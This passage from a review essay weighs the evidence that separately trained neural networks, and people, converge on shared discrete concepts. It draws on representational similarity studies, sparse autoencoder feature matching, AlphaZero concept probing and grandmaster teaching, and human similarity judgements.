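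Shi and colleagues point out that some decline is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to an item than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Keeping k fixed therefore makes the test finer as the collection grows, just as going from k = 2 to k = 1 did with the five items. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. But the finer test doesn't explain the whole decline, because pairs of networks with the same sense still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Two image networks have fine details in common that an image network and a language model don't share.

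*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by giving pictures the wrong captions. Similarity scores were clearly lower when the captions described something quite different, but stayed high when only the details were wrong.

Poor captions might explain the difference, since a language model can't represent a pose that the caption doesn't mention. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions improved the match between image networks and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100–250 words. Agreement between an image network and a language model, measured by CKA, was then 83–92% of that between two image networks. The figure was 51–58% on a stricter measure, which ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity and compares the rankings.

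They concluded that the two kinds of network share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. Much of the shared layout lay in three directions of variation. With only those three, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Networks with the same sense agreed about the other directions, so those were not just noise. Their conclusion fits less well with the result for pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Fine differences should matter most there, yet the figure for rankings was 77–85%, higher than for all pictures together.

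*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that separately trained image networks and language models scored above 0.3 on 1,024 pictures with carefully written captions. That is about twice the original maximum, so the Wikipedia captions had lowered the original scores. For comparison, two networks with the same sense scored about 0.5. Surprisingly, the separately trained networks also outscored CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. A network can evidently pair pictures with their captions well without arranging the pictures and captions in the same way.

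### The trend with capability

Wentworth expects learners to agree more as they become more capable, even when their senses are very different, so the trend in agreement matters more to the natural abstraction hypothesis than any single score.

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. The newer models scored higher than the older ones on tests of reasoning and general knowledge but did not match the image network any more closely. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. The original trend partly continued when the team measured ability by text prediction or a common-sense test, though many recent models are already close to the maximum on those measures.

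Herbst and colleagues traced much of the apparent plateau to the captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its match with an image network was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed, human-written ones. When another model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so a caption's accuracy and relevance seem to matter more than its length. The match also rose with performance on science questions but had no significant relationship with performance on school mathematics, which makes sense if what the networks share is knowledge of the visible world.

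More capable language models are more like image networks in how they group items broadly, but there is no sign so far that they share the finer arrangement. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, as in the original test. When Koepke and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among a million items, the trend disappeared, and it returned when they raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection.

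Neither result settles whether the plateau would last. Koepke and colleagues held the image network fixed, although they saw the same plateau with all four sizes they used. If similarity levelled off because image networks lag behind language models, an experimenter would have to improve both together to see the similarity rise again.

### What matching geometry implies about variables

Even a perfect score would not show that two networks use the same variables. Suppose one network represents gears by their speed ω and temperature T, and another stores the mixtures

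(ω + T)/√2 and (ω − T)/√2.

In suitable units, one gear has speed 3 and temperature 0, and another has speed 0 and temperature 4. The first network places them at (3, 0) and (0, 4), 5 units apart. The second places them at about (2.1, 2.1) and (2.8, −2.8), also 5 units apart. The second arrangement is a rotated and reflected copy of the first, so every distance is the same. CKA and the neighbour score are therefore both exactly 1, although only the first network has separate numbers for speed and temperature. These measures therefore can't provide evidence for or against discreteness.

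Two networks can also arrange items identically but divide them into different categories. In the five-item example, one network's boundary might fall between the cat and the car, which gives it a category for animals. Another's might fall between the wolf and the cat, which gives it a category for dogs and wolves but none for animals. Similar geometry still makes it easier to translate between the two sets of categories.

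Conversely, two networks can represent the same variables but have different nearest neighbours. Suppose both represent a car's pose and its make. Compared with a given car, a second car differs by 1 unit in pose and 3 in make, and a third differs by 3 in pose and 1 in make. If one network doubles differences in pose, the second car is nearer, at 3.6 units against 6.1. If the other doubles differences in make, the distances swap and the third car is nearer. The networks' nearest neighbours therefore differ, even though a simple rescaling would turn one representation into the other. This makes the collapse of the neighbour score in large collections weaker evidence against shared variables than it looks, since the collapse may partly reflect how much weight each network gives to the variables they share.

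*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that matching geometry may be a spurious correlation, which researchers can't rule out unless they also examine what the networks do with their representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, examined this by testing whether directions from one network have the same effect in another. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a network's internal activity would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to find the rotation that best mapped one network's directions onto another's, and tested it on the rest.

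In one test, researchers took the direction that leads from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text. They rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The model then identified the animal as an elephant. Between language models, a rotation was 92% as effective at steering the output as the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. But agreement between different families of language models rose with size only up to about a billion parameters.

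The model that answered questions about pictures had learned from pictures and text together, which could explain why the rotation worked. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never received text. Directions from a language model still raised the score of the intended category, even for categories that had not been used to fit the rotation, and directions from the classifiers also steered the language model. This is better evidence of convergence than a similarity score, because the directions affect the output in both networks. However, the classifiers learned from human category labels and the language model from human writing, so both learned categories that people had already made, such as dogs and elephants. The experiment shows that networks arrange these categories in similar ways, but not that they would form the same categories without human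 labels or writing.

Herbst and colleagues compressed each network's representations and found that about 100 dimensions preserved most of the match between pictures and captions, although the language models' representations originally had between 1,536 and 5,120. These dimensions are a candidate for a small summary of what a picture and its caption share. To test whether that summary is a natural latent, an experimenter could measure its mediation and redundancy errors, with the picture and the caption as the two parts.

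Even if both errors were small, the summary would still be a block of 100 numbers, and rotating it would not change any of these results. Researchers have to compare individual features to find out whether networks divide that block into the same separate concepts.

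## Whether separately trained networks contain the same individual features

If natural abstractions form a discrete set, two networks trained separately on the same data should have matching parts. For example, if one has a part that responds to dogs, the other should too. If the possible concepts form a continuum, each network could learn different mixtures of them, and few parts would match.

### Matching single units

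Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights, and all four were almost equally accurate. For each unit (a single number in a network's internal activity), they looked for the unit in another network whose activity rose and fell most closely with it.

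Some units had nearly perfect partners, but many had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share without one was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Some of the unmatched units corresponded to a group of units in the other network. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units in one network predicted a unit in the other fairly well, and in the second layer two or three were enough. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of units in each network covered the same range of patterns along different axes. For example, one network might use six units for human faces and another five, leaving one of the six without a match. In the deeper layers even weighted sums predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

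Units may also be the wrong things to compare. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so two networks could have the same concepts but spread them over their units differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a network's representation of an input, h, into a much longer list z that consists almost entirely of zeros. It then tries to rebuild h from z:

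z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the network's activity. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary. For example, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) used dictionaries of up to 131,072 features to describe lists of 3,072 numbers, with at most 128 features active for any one text.

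A sparse autoencoder has to keep most features at zero, which distinguishes between sets of axes that are geometrically equivalent. Suppose a network represents dogs along one axis and cars along another, and few photographs contain both. A photograph of a dog needs one active feature on these axes but two on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the constraint favors "dog" and "car" over their mixtures. Sparse autoencoders can therefore test discreteness only for concepts that are often absent. Every gear, for example, has both a speed and a temperature, so mixtures of those two need no more active features than the originals do.

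Features have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair up the features from two runs. They usually measure the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A common threshold for a match is 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so few matches happen by chance. However, features can count as a match even if their directions differ by up to 46 degrees.

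### Features in different language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different networks by how closely their activity matched on the same text, because directions in two networks aren't directly comparable. They discarded pairs that responded mostly to things like punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

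They then tested whether the two models arranged the remaining features alike. Between middle layers of Google's language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the feature directions lined up with a score of 0.70 out of 1 after the best linear transformation, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above chance.

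The two models therefore share some features and arrange them in similar ways. This is weak evidence for discreteness, because the filtering removed most of the features before the comparison, and rotating one model's axes would not change the main score. Lan and colleagues say that a notable fraction of features appear in only one autoencoder.

### Different features from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that autoencoders can learn different features even from a single network. They trained two on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and 42% of them had a match in the other. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30%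 had a match.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slightly. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were not obvious noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of it predicted well where it would be active, but the second autoencoder had no similar feature.

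The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew or as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than for an older type that penalises the total strength of all the features.

The network was the same each time, so differences between networks can't explain this disagreement. The disagreement also makes comparisons between networks hard to interpret. If two runs on one network share 42% of their features, two networks whose dictionaries also share 42% might contain exactly the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

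### More stable dictionaries

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. After 5 million tokens, the autoencoders already reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

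Ghosh and colleagues also proved that with enough data the features will match if training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition is very close to the discreteness claim itself, so the theorem can't be used to support discreteness.

More training data doesn't remove all the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half the features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. As training increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

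Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap than Paulo and Belrose did, partly because their test was easier. Paulo and Belrose required each pair of features to match both in the directions that detect a feature and in the directions that rebuild the activity from it. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that rebuild the activity, and their dictionaries were half the size.

The table compares types of autoencoder with about 60 features active at a time. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK learns to work with several numbers of active features.

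| Type | Variation in activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type of dictionary explained the least of the activity. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a dictionary that was stable and still explained most of what an ordinary one does, so they pooled the features from many TopK runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the activity as an ordinary dictionary. Other researchers have stabilised dictionaries by tying features to examples in the data or by forcing the features into a fixed order.

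Stability of this kind is useful for studying a network, but it is poor evidence that the network's concepts are discrete. Two runs tied to the same examples would produce matching features even if the concepts formed a continuum, and a dictionary built from the features that reappeared most often is bound to look stable. The half of the features that reappeared without either method are better evidence.

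### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues worked out what should happen if networks really do have discrete features. They assumed that a network's activity for an input x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where each a is a feature's direction, each z is its strength, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero. They proved that if the inputs include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied strengths, this description is essentially unique. Any other dictionary of the same size needs more active features for some inputs, and any smaller one needs at least twice as many.

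Their example is someone who usually sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need the new word plus another word meaning "without the pavement", so the description would be no shorter than with separate words for each. The theorem doesn't show that networks have such features. Its condition is also very hard to meet, since there are about 10⁴³⁹ ways to choose 128 features from 131,072.

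A second theorem implies that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still contain the most common ones, so these should reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on different text. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text encoders, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

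This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. If autoencoders reliably find common features but not rare ones, a larger dictionary will contain the same common features and a longer list of rare ones that differ from run to run.

The theory also explains why a general feature sometimes disappears as a dictionary grows. A dictionary with room for one feature about pets will learn "pet". With room for two, it may learn "pet dog" and "pet cat" and lose the general concept. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues saw this with words that begin with "a". The general feature was present in a dictionary of 512 features, became much less complete in medium-sized ones as features for "ab" and "ap" partly replaced it, and returned at 131,072. It no longer disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features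 at once, so the loss was due to the autoencoder's limits and the network still had the general concept.

Even in this theory, however, some directions are not unique. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, then for any λ of zero or more,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog)a_pet + z_dog(a_dog − λa_pet).

Both sides describe the same activity with the same number of features, but the direction for "dog" depends on λ, which can take any value, so the possible directions form a continuum. Each feature is still activated by the same inputs whatever the value of λ. Researchers testing discreteness should therefore compare when features are active as well as their directions. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini model's features and 66% of Nemotron's persisted across all the larger dictionaries.

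Peng and colleagues also compared the two models with each other. Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) had a partner in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to 21%. The matches include very specific concepts, such as trade tariffs and milkvetches (a group of plants). To judge whether 8% is low, one would need to know how many features two equally large dictionaries of a single model share by the same test.

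### Two explanations for the mismatch

The unstable features may arise because the network has no discrete concepts there for an autoencoder to find. Alternatively, the concepts may exist, but several dictionaries describe the network's activity equally well and each run produces one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the directions of all these features together covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run.

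They showed how this could happen with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs found the plane but divided it differently, and a feature learned there in one run had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another. The autoencoders therefore failed to identify the 20 discrete features in the plane, even though those features existed.

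GPT-2 is a much less extreme case than the artificial example, where the plane took up 2 of 32 dimensions. GPT-2's unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The same instability would also appear if the network's activity varied smoothly within the region and contained no separate features. The artificial example shows that this explanation is possible, but it doesn't rule out that the region does contain separate features.

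The stable features are harder to explain if the network has no discrete features. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When the team repeated the analysis on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the features was stable, so the stable features don't come only from the text or the autoencoder. Automatically written descriptions of the random network's features still scored well, which shows that a feature can be easy to describe without being part of what the network has learned.

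To decide between the two explanations for the unstable features, an experimenter would need to examine the region they cover without relying on any one dictionary's axes. Months and colours are useful test cases. Lan and colleagues mention that several language models arrange their features for months in a circle. Hues also form a circle but, unlike the twelve months, they blend into one another. An autoencoder might divide either circle differently on each run.

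The experimenter could first plot where real inputs fall within the region. Discrete concepts should produce separate clumps, and a continuum should produce an even spread. The experimenter could then move the network's activity round the circle in small steps and record the output. If the circle represents months, the output should stay the same for several steps and then switch, but if it represents hues, the output should change gradually. Image networks would suit colour tests better than language models, because text describes colours with a small number of separate words. Repeating the procedure on other separately trained networks would show whether their clumps correspond to the same concepts.

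This might work, since Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 hidden features in the artificial data by grouping inputs that activated only one unstable feature. The plot alone might not be conclusive, though. Peng and colleagues argue that discrete features can trace out smooth curves if they are often active together, as they found with features for dates and colours. The effect on the output would therefore be the more important measurement.

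### The same picture from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) adds to the evidence from autoencoders that networks can differ inside. It compares networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which variants should be the parents of the next generation. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with the same structure to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and adjusting them in the usual way to reduce its errors.

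Drawing each unit's activity across the whole picture showed what the unit did. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and continued through the later ones, and changing a single weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's units showed an irregular patchwork with no symmetry until the final output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

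Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because the network calculates the two sides of the face separately when one calculation would do, and entangled, because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others. Such networks would complicate feature matching. If one network stores a concept once and another stores it in several pieces, a one-to-one pairing will leave some pieces unmatched.

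The patchwork might have come from looking along the wrong axes, as with an autoencoder that divides a plane arbitrarily. To check this, the researchers plotted the activity along its principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways.

Networks that behave identically can therefore still differ internally. But the experiment is only a weak test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the network learned just one picture. The width of the skull's mouth never varied during training, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that a network would represent it separately. The bred network's tidy controls may also result from people choosing its ancestors. When earlier researchers used the same breeding algorithm to reproduce a fixed picture without human choices, the networks had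 more units and connections than the originals.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but their evidence is mostly inconsistent behaviour. For instance, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but they acknowledge that it may have learned either a single method of adding or just more special cases.

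They suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, to see whether a shared plan replaces the patchwork. This would be a much better test of the hypothesis if the mouths varied in width independently of everything else. The width could then be inferred from either side of the mouth, which would make it a natural latent over the two sides. A network that could draw new skulls accurately should come to represent width separately. If the patchwork persisted however many skulls the network learned, that would count against the hypothesis.

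## Whether machine concepts match human ones

Separately trained networks could all learn the same features without any of those features matching a human concept. Most of the networks compared so far learned from human writing or labels, so finding human concepts in them proves little. The best evidence on human-compatibility therefore comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that used neither. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any person.

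### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, and the search uses these to explore how the game might continue. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the search's choices and the final results.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. They treated a concept as a rule that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these rules and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.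 They also probed the raw board and the untrained network to see what training had added.

Probes could not read many concepts well until about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, but then quickly improved. According to a 2021 preprint of the study, probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards. They could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were barely readable at any point. Stockfish's measure of threats became less readable as AlphaZero approached its full strength.

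The most striking match didn't involve looking inside the network. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the pieces alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b),

where each d is one player's surplus of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values. They seem to follow from the rules of chess, so that anyone who plays well enough will find them, which is how the natural abstraction hypothesis says concepts should arise.

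Chess is an easy case, however, because AlphaZero's input has a separate grid for each type of piece and so already divides the board the way players do. The human concepts also seem to cover only part of what the network does. Most of them become no more readable after about the halfway point of the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

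In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognised human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers have to select a move and may no longer represent the concepts used to choose it, so a network that had used only human concepts could show the same decline.

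Probes trained on ordinary chess recognised well-placed knights with 84% accuracy in ordinary games and 72% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The network's play also drops close to amateur level in Chess960. Its concept of a well-placed knight therefore seems partly tied to familiar positions, as one might expect of a narrow learner.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

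AlphaZero may also have concepts that no person has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some and teach them to people. In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one continuation to several others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference, and looked for the direction v in the network's activity that had the smallest total weight and satisfied

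v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. (If the concept is something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

The researchers first checked a version of the method on themes that chess teachers already use. The 2023 preprint of the study reports that pushing AlphaZero's activity in the resulting directions could make it solve more puzzles on those themes. This is better evidence that the network uses human concepts than a probe's accuracy would be.

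The team kept an unknown concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. It also had to be easier to construct from the patterns of activity that AlphaZero's own games produce than from those that grandmasters' games produce, which removed 27.1% of the rest. In the main layer the team searched, AlphaZero's games produced only about 5% more independent patterns than grandmasters' games did, so by this measure there isn't much room for new concepts.

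Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, usually four per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. One improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the others went from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

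In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn move that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. A grandmaster who had missed all four puzzles on this concept solved two of four new ones after a lesson. The lesson on another concept, staying a pawn down in return for more space, went less well. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before that lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

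The main weakness of the grandmaster study is that it had no control group. Schut and colleagues also taught some student networks with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved much less. No grandmasters were taught this way, so they may simply have learned to look for the strange kind of move that AlphaZero tends to play. The team mentions this possibility but thinks it less likely with such experienced players.

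If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this supports the claim that general learners can acquire any concept from a common set when they need it. Wentworth expects people to be able to use most unfamiliar machine concepts, at least until machines have enough hardware for concepts too large for a human brain. But because of the teachability filter, the study shows only that some of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, not what share are.

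The same result counts against unprompted convergence. If the concepts are new, then people played chess for centuries without forming them. Schut and colleagues suggest that the differences come from goals and constraints. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent, gives no weight to how long a game takes and can calculate far more than a person. But AlphaZero plays only board games, so Wentworth could fairly exempt it as too narrow.

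Professional Go players may have been learning from machines on a larger scale. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Interdependence rose sharply after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and is now close to the level in games between neural networks. However, it began rising around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. A single number also can't show whether players learned the machines' concepts or just memorised their moves.

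### Picking the odd one out

To study everyday concepts, psychologists show people three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The largest collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

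Researchers summarise the judgements by giving each object a list of numbers x, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is then

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

A computer adjusts the lists to fit the judgements, and people then name each position, or dimension, by looking at which objects score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives 66 dimensions for human judgements, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "tubular".

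Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepted images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that each model's choices also yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to name, and that these aligned strongly with the human ones. The matching number of dimensions means little because it depends on the method; *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used only 45 for the human judgements. However, people combined appearance with meaning when making their choices, while the models relied more on meaning.

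Vision networks err in the opposite direction. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) simulated odd-one-out choices among 24,102 pictures using the activity of VGG-16, an image classifier. The network's choices also depended on a fairly short list of visual and semantic dimensions, but the visual ones dominated, unlike in people. Many of the dimensions looked easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with human ones revealed substantial differences.

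These opposite errors suggest that a learner's senses affect its concepts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people well on qualities such as emotion but poorly on those related to the senses and movement. An earlier preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. The image training seemed to help even with touch, which GPT-4 had never experienced. If the gap keeps closing as models improve, this would fit Wentworth's prediction for learners whose senses differ.

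Some human abstractions may also be hard to learn from text because people rarely put them into words. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) had people pass 7-by-7 patterns of coloured squares along a chain, each person copying the last one's pattern from memory. In other chains, every second person received a written description instead. Patterns passed on in words became simpler and turned into shapes such as stripes and checkerboards, whereas those passed on by sight were often hard to describe. Adding words made less difference when GPT-4 did the task, because its patterns were easy to describe either way. Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 relies on language even when it works from pictures. But people had five seconds to memorise each pattern, while GPT-4 only had to transcribe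 it, so memory may explain part of the difference.

### Typical members and brain scans

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on which items people place in a category and how typical each item is. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' internal groupings broadly matched the human categories, but similarities in their internal representations captured little of how people rank members by typicality.

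Shani and colleagues also found that the models compressed information more aggressively than people do. This counts against the argument that learners converge because they all need short summaries. If human categories are not the most compact ones, pressure to compress could push a machine away from them. A defender could reply that people use their categories to act and communicate as well as to store information, and that a more general machine would need to do the same.

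Brain scans provide a comparison that doesn't depend on words or choices. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured how widely each dimension of activity was shared across image networks with very different designs and training, then compared the networks with scans of people looking at photographs. The most widely shared dimensions best matched activity in human visual cortex. Keeping only the most widely shared dimensions, fewer than ten per network, barely reduced each network's similarity to the brain.

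This is some of the best evidence that machines converge on representations similar to people's. If the networks matched each other only because of quirks of their design, there would be no reason for brains to match them too. But a brain scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether the finer details match. The result also doesn't show whether concepts are discrete, since each dimension may mix several.

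*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) reports that people judge similarity in much the same way from pictures as from language, and that these judgements resemble activity in high-level visual areas. Language-based models predicted the judgements best. People evidently have concepts that don't depend on a single sense, and text contains a lot of information about those concepts.

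### Tree units and human training material

When Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, one of the best-known examples of a network learning a human concept came from an image generator. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined a network that had learned to produce pictures of churches. It found units that were active wherever the network drew trees, and switching these units off removed trees from the pictures. Nobody had given the network a label for trees. The result was encouraging, but the researchers found the units by comparing the network's activity with a list of human categories, and that method can't show what share of the network's concepts are human.

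Each of these learners received some help from people:

| Learner | Human material in its training | What a match with human concepts is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules, and a board already divided into pieces | Strong evidence, but only about chess |
| Church generator | Photographs that people chose to take, without labels | Moderate evidence about common visible objects |
| VGG-16 | Photographs sorted into 1,000 human categories | Little evidence about categories of object, more about colours and textures |
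| ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision | Vast amounts of human writing | Little evidence, since the text describes what people find similar |

For the last two rows, a mismatch is more informative than a match because the models were trained on human data. VGG-16 learned human categories, but its measure of similarity still depended mainly on appearance. Language models were trained on text containing many remarks about birds, but did not learn which birds people find typical.

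### Patterns that people do not see

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, are a more serious mismatch. An altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person, but the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence.

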